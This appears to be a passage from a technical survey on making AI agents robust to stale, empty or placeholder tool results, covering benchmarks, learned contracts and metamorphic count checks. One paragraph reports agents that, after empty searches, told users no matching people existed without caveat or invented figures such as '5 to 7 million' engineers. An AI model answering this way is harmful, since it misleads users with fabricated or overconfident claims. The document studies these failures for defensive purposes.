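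Whether data is out of date depends on the task. For example, an agent might receive a shop's stock count at 09:30 that was taken at 08:00 and shows 26 boxes. If the agent has to reorder when fewer than 20 boxes remain, and the shop never sells more than six a day, the count is recent enough for 24 hours because stock can't fall below 20 in that time. But the agent might instead have to tell a café owner on the phone whether 25 boxes are ready to collect. "Yes" would be wrong if the shop had sold two boxes since 08:00, so the agent might need a count less than 15 minutes old, and this one was already stale when it arrived.

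The age limit depends on the value as well as the task. If the employee had counted 21 boxes, two sales would have changed the reordering decision, and a limit of a day would be far too long.

An agent's view of a screen can go out of date within a few seconds. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer screen, including one that had to click on a moving balloon. It held the response time fixed and changed only which view of the screen supplied the click coordinates. At the higher balloon speeds, clicks based on the first view always missed, and those based on the latest view always hit.

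### Old data that is still true

The age of a value is only a proxy for whether it has changed, which is what the agent needs to know. To track actual changes, *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulated a company's software licences, staff, prices and contracts over time and recorded every change in a ledger. An agent then answered 180 questions from copies of this data. A wrong answer counted as a freshness error if it matched the ledger at the time of the data's last refresh, and as a reasoning error otherwise.

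The system refreshed licence assignments and user status daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. With copies first made 28 days earlier, it made 4 freshness errors, compared with 45 when refreshing was switched off. All 4 errors with refreshing on came from prices. The contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. The risk therefore depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change, which a developer can measure for each kind of data. The experiment used one model and synthetic data, so its error counts don't show how common such errors are in real companies.

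### Four checks and how they fail

| Check | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read the date field | A date in the result | There is no date, or it records something else |
| Compare the date with the clock | The current time and the task's limit | Nobody has set a limit, or the agent ignores the comparison |
| Call the tool again | A route to the original data | The second call returns the same cached copy |
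| Ask a second source | A source with its own data | Both sources read the same old copy |

If a result has no date, the harness can record when the call took place, but that gives only the age of the agent's reading. A date can also be misleading:

```json
{"sku": "CF-100", "on_hand": 26, "timestamp": "2026-12-05T09:30:02Z"}
```

If `timestamp` records when the tool sent its reply, every result looks seconds old, including last month's count. A date of last change can make current data look old. If nobody has bought filters for three weeks, the record may carry a three-week-old date and still be correct. HTTP avoids this problem by letting a cache check with the server whether its copy is still valid. If it is, the copy's age resets to zero, although the content hasn't changed.

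Dates are most useful when an agent has to choose between versions of a fact. But *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, found that rules based on clean timestamps worked except on the facts that changed most.

Calling the tool again fails as a check when a cache answers the second call. Under the HTTP standard, a client can ask for newer data, but caches don't have to comply, and a response without an `Age` header may still have come from a cache.

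A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's data. A stock page and a stock tool that both read the 09:00 copy will agree even if that copy is out of date. Delivery and sales records are better, because the agent can add the deliveries since 08:00 to the count, subtract the sales and see whether 26 still makes sense.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach an optional `lastModified` date to content and to resources, such as files that an agent reads, according to *Class Annotations* in its documentation for C# developers. The date is intended for the client software, so the harness has to check it or show it to the model.

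Since July 2026, servers must also state how long some results stay fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a page of the specification, defines a field called `ttlMs`, a lifetime in milliseconds, and considers a result fresh while

now < time received + `ttlMs`

The lifetime starts when the client receives the response, whereas HTTP's starts when the server generates it. A record that was already an hour old when the server sent it therefore still gets its full lifetime. The specification calls the lifetime a hint, not a guarantee, since the data may change before it runs out. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced the field, explains that without it a client can't tell a list that changes daily from one that changes every second. It also notes that a server could set too long a lifetime and leave clients with old data.

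The requirement covers listing tools, prompts and resources, and reading resources. It doesn't cover `tools/call`, the operation that runs a tool, so a stock lookup can still return a count with no sign of its age.

Caching can also stop a repeat query from fetching fresh data. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, from the Python documentation, explains that the client's cache is on by default. If an agent reads the same resource twice within the cached copy's lifetime, the second read comes from the cache and never reaches the server, so the test harness has to force a new fetch. Model Context Protocol's *Cache responses*, the equivalent page for TypeScript, describes a "refresh" mode that always fetches the data again and a "bypass" mode that skips the cache.

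### Stale data in AgentCheck

Few tests report stale data separately. In ReliabilityBench, for example, Gupta tested only timeouts, rate limits and partial responses one at a time. *AgentCheck* does report it separately. Its makers tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The table gives the number of passes, with timeouts, server errors and refused access combined as explicit errors:

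| Agent | Explicit errors (of 30) | Stale (of 10) | Contradictory (of 10) | Irrelevant (of 10) | Empty (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 30 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason-then-act loop | 30 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| All five | 134 of 150 | 25 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

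The agents passed 89% of the scenarios with explicit errors and 42 to 52% of those with each kind of bad data. Stale data was not the hardest kind on average, but the agents' scores varied least on it. Every agent passed between 4 and 6 of the stale scenarios, while scores for empty results ranged from 1 to 9. DeepSeek, the strongest agent overall, did no better on stale data than GPT-4.1 mini.

With only ten scenarios per fault, a difference of one or two passes between agents means little. The makers also wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis.

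In the India population scenario, the three agents that failed ignored the response's `year` field. One of them, Llama, named the 2011 census as its source but still called the figure "the current population". DeepSeek pointed out that the census wasn't current and added a 2024 estimate.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) warns testers against marking old facts with words such as "outdated" or "legacy", because a system can then pass by reading the label. The paper reports that removing a marker from an earlier benchmark lowered the accuracy of the systems compared by up to 14 points. AgentCheck's `year` field is a fairer clue, since the agent still has to compare it with the present.

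AgentCheck's makers then tried fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. One repeated a failed call, one checked the fields of each result, and one scanned results for planted instructions. These are the passes out of ten:

| Fault | No fix | Retry | Field check | Scan | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stale | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
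| Irrelevant | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Retrying solved the timeouts, and the three fixes together raised the number of empty-result scenarios Llama passed from 1 to 7. Llama passed 3 or 4 stale-data scenarios regardless of the fix. This is unsurprising, since a stale result triggers no retry, has all its fields and contains no planted instructions. Without a fix, Llama passed 8 server-error scenarios in the comparison of agents but 5 here, so the small changes in the table could be noise.

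The makers suggest comparing timestamps in the harness or setting explicit rules for how recent each source must be. They tested neither, but other experiments have tested parts of the idea.

### Agents' sense of elapsed time

A tool result can also go out of date after the agent has read it, for instance when a user returns to a conversation after a week. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents take this into account. Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 situations, from stock markets to published regulations. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the question, and asked people which of the two responses they would prefer. They kept the 3,016 cases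 where the preference was clear.

The score averages how often a model made a new call when one was needed and how often it made none when none was needed. Guessing scores 50%, as does calling the tool every time. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%. Most models responded to timestamps by calling tools more often, whether or not people thought a new call was needed. They also called tools more often as conversations grew longer, perhaps because they treated the number of messages as a measure of time.

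Telling the models to "be aware of the time elapsed" had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training on human preferences produced large gains in the small models tested. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Some tool outputs have a time limit, such as a download link that expires. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with such outputs, and the best model completed 77.8% of them. That score also depends on copying the output exactly, so it doesn't isolate how well models handle time. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 which rule it had broken and let it try again, it recovered from some copying mistakes but not from timing ones. Being told that it had waited too long didn't give it a useful next step. An expired link is at least refused when the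 agent uses it, but an outdated stock count can look the same as a current one.

### Comparing the dates in code

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* that agents can know the date and still not act on it. In one conversation from the paper, a user books a health check for 6 May and makes notes on how to prepare. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to spend the evening. The agent has a clock tool, but nothing in the conversation shows whether the user went to the check.

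The researchers ran such conversations with five models, 30 and 120 days after the event. When the prompt didn't give the date, four of the models called the clock in 105 of 112 runs, and in 104 of those the reasoning mentioned that the event had passed. Yet in 42 of the 92 scorable runs, the agent still treated the event as upcoming, for example by advising the user how to prepare. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 runs, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21.

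The researchers then supplied more of the answer. Each row compares the same conversations with and without the extra information:

| Information supplied | Event treated as upcoming, without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| Clock result already in the conversation | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Both dates, and whether the event has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

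The last of these, which code can produce with a single subtraction, removed the error completely. However, about half the answers then suggested that the user had attended, though nobody had recorded this. The word search used to get that figure also counted hedged mentions, so the true share is probably lower.

Cheng and colleagues also tried stating the elapsed time directly, but saw little improvement. The results probably differ because whether 6 May has passed is a yes-or-no question, while "three hours have elapsed" leaves the model to judge how quickly a stock count goes out of date. This suggests that the harness should also apply the task's limit and give the model a finding such as "this count is 2 hours 15 minutes old, and the limit for this task is 15 minutes". Neither study tested such a message on stale tool results.

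If the harness can see when the source changes, it doesn't need a limit on the data's age. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a reading as stale once it differs from what a new reading of the same source would return. In the paper's example, an agent reads that orders of $100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to $50, and the agent tells a customer that a $60 order doesn't qualify.

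Their system, Concord, links each tool result in the conversation to its source. When the source changes, it replaces the old text, or removes it and makes the agent read the source again. They tested it on 40 questions in which a file changed just after the agent had read it:

| Model | No help | Notice that the file changed | Must view the changes | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 of 40 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
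| GLM 5.2 | 15 of 40 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 of 40 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

A notice that the file had changed fixed fewer than half of the failures, similar to a general warning. Making the agent view the changes worked better but took about seven or eight steps per question, compared with four or five with Concord. The perfect scores come from a favourable setting, with local files and edits that Concord was built to detect. For a remote stock database, the harness would have to poll for changes or rely on the server to send notifications.

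## Checking for empty results, default values and missing fields

An old stock count may come with a date that the harness can compare with the clock, but an empty list, or a zero that stands for "unknown", rarely comes with anything similar to check. Code can easily check that a list has entries, that a required field is present or that a number is positive, but empty lists and zeros are often correct. In experiments, such checks caught most bad results that broke a tool's usual pattern but few that looked ordinary. For one common cause of misleading empty results, the best remedy was a more precise tool description, which prevented the bad request.

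### What an empty list can mean

Suppose the shop needs a new supplier, and its agent searches a wholesale directory for the category `coffee_filters` and gets an empty list. The directory may have no filter suppliers, or it may list them under `paper_goods` and not recognise `coffee_filters`. Li and colleagues point out that HTTP, the protocol that carries most such requests, has no status code that distinguishes the two cases. A message may not distinguish them either. "Query executed, no rows returned", an example from *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, would be true in both cases.

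*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for writing specifications for company agents, gives every piece of evidence an agent needs one of four statuses: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. The harness must never turn an empty match or a lookup error into a zero or a "false". If a required item isn't resolved, the agent must abstain or pass the decision to a person, and name the missing item.

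Whether an empty match proves absence depends on how complete the source is. If the shop's own order system records every order, an empty list of open orders shows that no filters are on the way. An empty list from a directory that covers only some suppliers shows very little. The scheme also relies on the tool to report a misunderstood query as an error, but the directory that doesn't recognise `coffee_filters` would report an empty match instead.

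### Removing a filter to see whether it works

Li and colleagues found such cases by comparing several calls to the same service. For each filter, they did the following:

1. They sent a query without the filter, twice.
2. They sent the same query with a valid value for the filter.
3. They sent it again with an altered value of the kind a language model might write, such as `vice_president` for `vp`.

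For each response they recorded the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five rows, and then classified the altered call:

| Response to the altered value | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error message | Honest error |
| The same as with the valid value | The service understood the variant |
| Empty, although the valid value finds rows | Silent empty result |
| The same as without the filter | The service silently ignored the filter |
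| Anything else | The service silently reinterpreted the value |

A single response can't show whether a tool ignored a filter. In the people search described earlier, the researchers could tell that the service had ignored the company size filter only because the same query without that filter returned the same count.

If even the valid value changes nothing, either every record already satisfies the filter or the service always ignores it, and the test can't distinguish the two. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of their 135 parameters for this reason, so they probably undercounted silent failures. They excluded another 22 because the service rejected the value they had thought valid.

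Small result sets cause a similar problem. Of 19 free-text parameters checked for filters that never work, nine seemed to have no effect. The evidence was conclusive for only two, where the query returned more than 246 million rows. The other seven queries returned between 2 and 50 rows, and a working filter may have nothing to remove from so few.

Live data also changes between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042. Li and colleagues repeated each base query to learn how much variation to allow.

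### Rules in prose and rules in the schema

A service can describe its accepted values in prose, for a person or a model to read, or list them in its schema as an enumeration, which a program can enforce. Schemas can also set a format or numeric limits. Li and colleagues audited 2,501 public API descriptions containing 721,320 parameters. Only 7.5% of the parameters had an enumeration, and 15.2% had at least one rule that a program could check. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

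These figures measure how often a gap exists, not how often it causes a failure. Just 0.3% of parameters had their accepted values listed only in prose. The rate was 2.4% in a smaller commercial collection, perhaps because people write more of those descriptions by hand, whereas software that generates descriptions from code copies the enumerations automatically.

The researchers then sent 219 altered calls to live services from 27 vendors, covering the 71 parameters that remained. The services understood 47 of the variants. The other 172 calls divided sharply by the form of the rule:

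| Where the service states its rule | Honest errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

Li and colleagues reached every vendor through Monid, an intermediary that checks each request against the schema before passing it on. This check produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those requests never reached the vendors. The perfect score for schema rules therefore mainly shows that a validator catches what a schema allows it to check, and doesn't show that vendors with precise schemas handle bad requests more honestly. The result is still useful because a developer can run the same kind of validator in the harness.

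The silent failures are more informative about the vendors because those requests passed Monid's check and then failed at the service. But the sample covers only inexpensive, read-only services available through Monid, so 44 of 61 is not an estimate for services in general.

All 113 error messages from the intermediary named the invalid parameter and listed its allowed values. The 14 from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent could not tell from them what to correct.

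All four researchers list Monid as an affiliation and disclose the competing interest. They argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors behind Monid and do not favour Monid. That is only partly reassuring, because a study in which an intermediary's validator catches the errors is good publicity for an intermediary like Monid. The audit of public API descriptions doesn't depend on Monid, and the researchers released the data and a record identifier for every call.

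### What agents did with the empty results

Li and colleagues next gave the services to twelve models, with tasks in ordinary English. One parameter, a person's department, had the description "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The service accepts `hr` but returns nothing for `human_resources`, and it files information security under `it`. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service didn't recognise. For two other parameters, whose descriptions gave more of the accepted terms, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

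Adding one line to the schema that listed the accepted departments cut failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. With the list in the schema, the model can choose from it and a validator can reject any value that isn't on it.

Without the fix, agents rarely recovered. The researchers ran 192 full conversations, in which an agent could make further calls before answering, and 94 ended with an empty result. Agents tried another value in 11 of those 94 (12%) but never found the right one. One agent tried the sensible synonyms "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the right value was `it`. Another removed the filter and got a result of 42,619,384 people from every department.

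In 41% of the 94 conversations, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. In 12% it invented a figure, such as "5 to 7 million" engineers. The researchers count the agent as having detected the problem only in the 12% of conversations where it retried. That understates how often the agent had doubts, since most of the answers contained a hedge. But a hedge leaves the user to find the mistake without being able to see the query.

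The same experiment with two more vendors produced no empty results in 355 calls. One service didn't document its language codes, but the models used standard ones, such as `en`, without being told. The other listed the options for a car's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. When the user asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 calls and received a plausible list of the wrong cars.

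Only a comparison with the user's request would expose this mistake. Removing the filter would not, because the filter works. Adding the full list to the schema also prevented the mistake, but an enumeration doesn't help if a tool returns an empty list because of a missing permission or an error that it concealed.

### Empty results that explain themselves

A tool can also state why it found nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested how agents respond to different wordings. The researchers took 257 questions and removed the answers from a searchable copy of Wikipedia. An ordinary search would still return loosely related passages, so they also tried an empty list, a statement that the index might not contain the information, and the same statement with advice to try a different query or answer "unknown". This is how often three of the models abstained:

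| Search result | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely related passages | 15.2% | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| Empty list | 85.6% | 25.3% | 2.3% |
| Explanation | 90.7% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| Explanation and advice | 94.9% | 69.6% | 6.2% |

The small Qwen model stopped when it received an empty list, while Haiku needed to be told what to do. Sonnet almost never abstained and instead answered from memory. With the empty list, it was wrong or hedged on 33.1% of the questions, so its memory was fairly reliable for facts from Wikipedia, but no model can recall current data such as this morning's stock count.

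In this comparison, the tool had information about which questions had no answer in the index, which a real search tool doesn't have. A tool can explain an empty result correctly only if it can identify the cause, and when the researchers used a program that estimated this from the search engine's relevance scores, the explanation raised Haiku's abstention rate only from 15.6% to 18.7%.

### Placeholders that look like data

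Researchers on data quality call a placeholder that resembles a real value a disguised missing value. Ronald Pearson described the problem in 2006. Hua and Pei (2007), in *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data*, give the example of an online form that preselects "male", so the database records customers who skip the question as male. Other customers who don't want to reveal their birthday choose 1 January, the first entry in each menu. One well-known medical data set contains blood pressures of zero, and Hua and Pei note that many machine-learning studies had treated it as complete.

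Strict validation rules can make missing data harder to detect. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists mandatory fields among the causes of disguised missing values. If a database rejects blanks, someone enters a default to satisfy the rule. A developer who makes `on_hand` a required field may therefore get a zero where the tool used to return nothing, and the zero hides that the count is missing.

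A type check accepts these placeholders because 0 is a valid integer and 1970-01-01 is a valid date. Other checks catch some of them:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type | "N/A" in a number field | 0, −1 and 1970-01-01 |
| Range | −1 boxes, or a count dated before the shop opened | 0 boxes |
| Allowed values | "TEST" as a product category | A default that is on the list, such as "other" |
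| Known placeholders | −99 or 9999 | A placeholder that nobody has listed |
| Suspicious frequency | A 0 that appears throughout the catalogue | A placeholder that appears only once or twice |

Code can easily check each value against a list of known placeholders, but *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* (2025) notes that placeholders not defined in advance are difficult to find automatically. A list also produces false alarms. *ptype* (2019), a program that infers column types, can recognise −99 as a missing value in a column of integers, but sometimes flags a −1 or −99 that is a real measurement.

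### Finding a default by its frequency

If a shop's database stores 0 for every product that nobody has counted, zeros will be common. But many products may really have sold out, so frequency alone is weak evidence. Hua and Pei therefore check whether the records with the suspicious value resemble a random sample of the whole table. Records with a placeholder tend to, because people skip a question or forget a count more or less at random. Records that share a real value usually have something else in common.

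To measure the resemblance, they compare how pairs of other values occur together. For two values *a* and *b*, the correlation is

*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))

where *P* is the share of records with the value or values. It equals 1 if the two are unrelated. Suppose 10% of a shop's products come from one supplier, 20% are filters, and 8% are both. The correlation is 0.08 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 4, so the two occur together four times as often as they would by chance.

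If the products with a stock of 0 are a random sample, the correlation among them will also be about 4. But if the zeros are real because that supplier missed a delivery, all of those products come from that supplier, so *P*(*a*) is 1, *P*(*a*, *b*) equals *P*(*b*), and the correlation is 1.

Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues (2018), in *FAHES*, turn this comparison into a score between 0 and 1. They take the logarithm of each correlation and compute

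1 / (1 + |difference between the two logarithms|)

and then average over the records. With correlations of 4 in both places, this pair scores 1, which suggests a placeholder. With 4 and 1, it scores 1 / (1 + 1.386), or about 0.42.

The method fails when a real value is spread evenly. Hua and Pei give the example of the tax deadline, because people of every kind file on the last day. They advise against using the method on a column where most of the common values look like random samples. It also finds nothing if each missing entry gets a different, random value.

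Qahtan and colleagues checked 100 tables from public and scientific collections by hand and found placeholders in more than half. Their detector combines the frequency test with checks for odd formats and extreme numbers. On 32 tables from five collections, it found 73 to 98% of the placeholder values, depending on the collection, but only 37 to 52% of the values it flagged were placeholders. The frequency test alone found 21 to 69% of the placeholder values. Such a detector is useful for giving a person a short list to review, but it would be unreliable for blocking data automatically.

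The frequency test also needs a whole table, but an agent looking up coffee filters sees only one record. A developer could run the test on the stock database or a log of the tool's past results, then add any placeholders it finds to the list that the harness checks.

### Placeholders in tables that models analyse

Models miss even obvious placeholders when they analyse a whole table. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested this with 53 tasks based on real data, such as calculating the average fare per mile of a set of taxi rides. They damaged up to 10% of the rows, for instance by changing a fare to −1.00, so that a plain calculation gave the wrong answer. The models could run code, and the prompt told them to watch for missing values, placeholders and other errors. These are the percentages of correct answers:

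| Model | Clean table | Missing values | Placeholders and invalid entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 |

These models are out of date, but newer ones had the same difficulty in a follow-up from October 2026. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 154 of the damaged tables by hand, covering all of the benchmark's error types. They gave three newer models the original table, the same table with every relevant error marked, or a repaired table. Marking the errors changed accuracy only slightly. With code available, the models scored 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones.

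When a table contains bad cells, a model has to decide whether it can recover the right value from other columns or should leave out the row. The models often got this wrong even when the exact cells were marked. A check that removes or corrects a placeholder before the model sees it should therefore help more than one that only flags it, at least for calculations over tables.

The position of an error also mattered. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues moved the damaged rows from the top of a table to the bottom, the share of tables in which Qwen Plus found all of them rose from 61.1% to 72.8%, even though row order did not affect the correct answer.

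### Learning a contract from clean runs

Most of the checks above test one value against a fixed rule. A contract gathers such rules for a tool, and a developer can write it by hand, take it from a schema or learn it from clean runs. *Outcome Monitors*, the detector introduced earlier, uses the last method. It collects a tool's results from runs without faults and keeps each rule that held every time, provided that it has seen enough examples:

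| Rule | Example for the shop | Clean results needed |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields and types | Every result has `on_hand`, and it is an integer | All observed results |
| Matching request | The `sku` in the result equals the one requested | At least 2 |
| Positive value | `on_hand` is above 0 | At least 3 |
| Allowed values | `status` is "active" or "discontinued" | At least 4, with no more than 8 different values |
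| Fixed relation | `filters` = 100 × `boxes` | At least 4, with 3 or more different values |
| Date order | `ordered_on` is not later than `delivered_on` | At least 2 |

The program learns that a field is required if it appears in every clean result. It finds fixed relations by checking whether one straight-line formula fits all the examples for a pair of numeric fields. It considers the allowed-values rule only for fields whose names suggest a category, and the date rule only for three particular pairs of fields. For their main test, the researchers built contracts containing 15,041 rules from 400 clean workflows in under two seconds, without calling a model. They divided the workflows into five groups and tested each group with rules learned from the other four.

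Rules learned this way describe what has happened so far, which may not always hold. If no product sold out during the clean runs, the program learns that `on_hand` is always above 0 and raises a false alarm the first time a product sells out. Learned rules are therefore not exact checks, which every correctly working tool must pass.

Rules are less likely to raise false alarms when they draw on more data and knowledge of the business. For a simulated shop in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the researchers derived the rules from the whole order database. One rule was that the payments for an order must equal the total price of its items unless the order was cancelled. The detector raised one false alarm in 100 clean runs.

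### How many faults the contracts caught

The researchers tested the detector on harder workflows from ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, and on faults derived from the production incidents that Wu documented:

| Detector | Test | Faults detected | False alarms on correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, schema only | ToolMaze | 55% | 18% |
| Learned contracts | ToolMaze | 79.6% | 1.39% |
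| Learned contracts | Incident faults | About 46% | Not measured |

The 18% for the schema-only version is odd, since correct results should match a tool's schema. Presumably many normal results in ToolMaze didn't. The learned contracts avoided this problem because they were based on what the tools actually returned. They were available for 94.2% of the faulty results and caught 84.5% of those.

The false-alarm rate is per tool result, so an agent that reads many results is more likely to get at least one false alarm. In a separate test on clean workflows, 14 of 114 runs (12%) contained at least one. The detector's warnings also changed how many tasks agents completed, but the completion rate depends on how agents respond to warnings as well as on detection.

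ToolMaze probably overstates how well the detector works, because rules of this kind are good at catching the impossible values and missing fields that ToolMaze contains. On the incident faults, the detector caught 83% of corrupted structured values but only 22% of corruptions inside plausible text. It caught 8 of 10 results in which the fields had shifted position, much like the parser failure in Wu's system. It caught 1 of 9 in which a wrong identifier had replaced the right one, and none of the 8 truncated outputs, because a rule about types and ranges can't tell that a paragraph has been shortened.

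The researchers also ran the detector on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. For each tool, it learned rules from 45 responses and checked 20 others. It flagged 0.80% of the responses it checked, and all the alarms came from 54 of the tools. Some alarms were clearly justified. An airport service had marked a response as successful although it contained only a message that the airport code was invalid, and a cryptocurrency service had returned an empty object instead of its market data. But 62% of the alarms concerned a field the detector hadn't seen before, which is often harmless. The researchers didn't check every alarm, so this test gives no detection rate.

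### How many alarms are right

When faults are rare, a false-alarm rate of 1.39% can make most alarms false. Suppose a tool returns 10,000 results, of which 100 (1%) are wrong. The detector catches about 80 of the wrong results and raises false alarms on about 138 (1.39%) of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 80 of its 218 alarms, or 37%, are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of results that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

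*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Detector | 1% of results faulty | 10% of results faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only (55% detected, 18% false alarms) | 3% | 25% |
| Learned contracts (79.6%, 1.39%) | 37% | 86% |
| Learned contracts on incident faults (46%, assuming 1.39%) | 25% | 79% |

Tests with injected faults usually have about as many faults as the right-hand column, or more, since a test without faults would show little about detection. A working shop is probably closer to the left-hand column. A detector whose alarms are nearly always right in a test may therefore raise mostly false alarms in use, and both people and agents tend to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. The real recordings are somewhat encouraging, because a detector that flags 0.80% of all results there can't have a false-alarm rate much above 0.80%.

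When faults are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more faults. With 1% of results faulty, raising the detection rate from 79.6% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 37% to 42%. Halving the false-alarm rate would increase it to 54%. A developer might therefore drop the rule that `on_hand` is always positive, even though it would catch some default zeros, and keep the rule that the result must contain the requested product code, which a working stock tool should never break.

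## Checking that results change when they should

A wrong stock count can have the right fields, a recent date and an ordinary value, so it can pass every check described so far. The harness can still test it by sending the tool a related query and comparing the two results. For example, if a search returns the same number of results when a filter's value changes, the tool is probably ignoring the filter. This comparison caught 26 of 28 ignored filters in a survey of public research databases. Such checks need extra calls, and they miss mistakes that the tool repeats in every result.

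### Relations between answers

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to work out. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is hard, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest route back must have the same length. If the program reports two different lengths, at least one is wrong.

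Another example involves empty results. Suppose a search program reports that a huge database doesn't contain a certain entry, and scanning the whole database to confirm this would take too long. The tester can instead search for an entry known to exist. If the program can't find that entry either, the search is broken. If the program finds it, the original "not found" is more credible, though it could still be wrong.

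A metamorphic relation is a property that links the answers to two or more requests and that every correct program must satisfy. Segura, Parejo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, sorted the relations that suit web services into six patterns and tested them on Spotify and YouTube. Each pattern exposed a real fault:

| Expected relation | Requests | What came back |
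|---|---|---|
| Identical results | An album search, then the same search with larger pages | Spotify: 21 albums, then 27 |
| Same items in any order | A video search, then the same search sorted by date | YouTube: 15 videos, then none |
| A subset | An album search, then only albums playable in Spain | Spotify: 35 albums, then 45 |
| No overlap | Videos published before a date, and after it | YouTube: some videos in both lists |
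| Parts that add up | Albums matching "mended", then those with and without the word "with" | Spotify: 27 albums, but 1 + 25 in the parts |
| Only the requested difference | Uploads that allow or forbid other sites to embed the video | YouTube: embedding allowed every time |

The researchers wrote 60 relations for the two services, and 21 of them failed in at least one test. They traced the failures to 11 faults, and the services' developers or other users confirmed 10 of these. Neither service returned an error in these cases, and each answer would have looked normal on its own.

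### The count identity

Segura and colleagues ran their tests in advance, as a developer would. SilentGuard, built by Dip and colleagues, is part of the harness and applies relations while an agent is working. Its main check covers questions of the form "how many records match these conditions?"

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 tissue samples, of which 120 are human, and the agent asks how many are human liver samples. Every human sample either comes from the liver or doesn't, so the counts should satisfy

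*N*(human, liver) + *N*(human, not liver) = *N*(human)

where *N* is the count the service returns. After the agent's query, the harness sends the other two queries itself. A correct service returns 30, 90 and 120, and 30 + 90 = 120. If the service ignores the liver filter, it returns 120 each time, and the sum is 240 instead of 120. The harness can tell that something is wrong without knowing that the right answer is 30.

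The table shows how the identity responds to several faults that Dip and colleagues injected, with invented numbers:

| What the service does | Human, liver | Human, not liver | Human | Does the identity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | Yes |
| Ignores the liver filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | No, 240 ≠ 120 |
| Joins conditions with "or" instead of "and" | 140 | 380 | 120 | No, 520 ≠ 120 |
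| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No, 10 ≠ 5 |
| Adds 1 to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | No, 122 ≠ 121 |
| Ignores the word "not" | 30 | 30 | 120 | No, 60 ≠ 120 |
| Ignores the human filter | 50 | 350 | 400 | Yes |
| Counts "liver tumour" as "liver" | 36 | 84 | 120 | Yes |

A service that ignores the human filter passes this test because all three counts cover all species and still add up. SilentGuard therefore repeats the test for every condition. To test the human filter, it checks that the agent's count plus the count for "not human, liver" equals the count for "liver". The faulty service returns 50 for all three, so it fails because 50 + 50 ≠ 50. A query with *k* conditions needs 2*k* extra queries.

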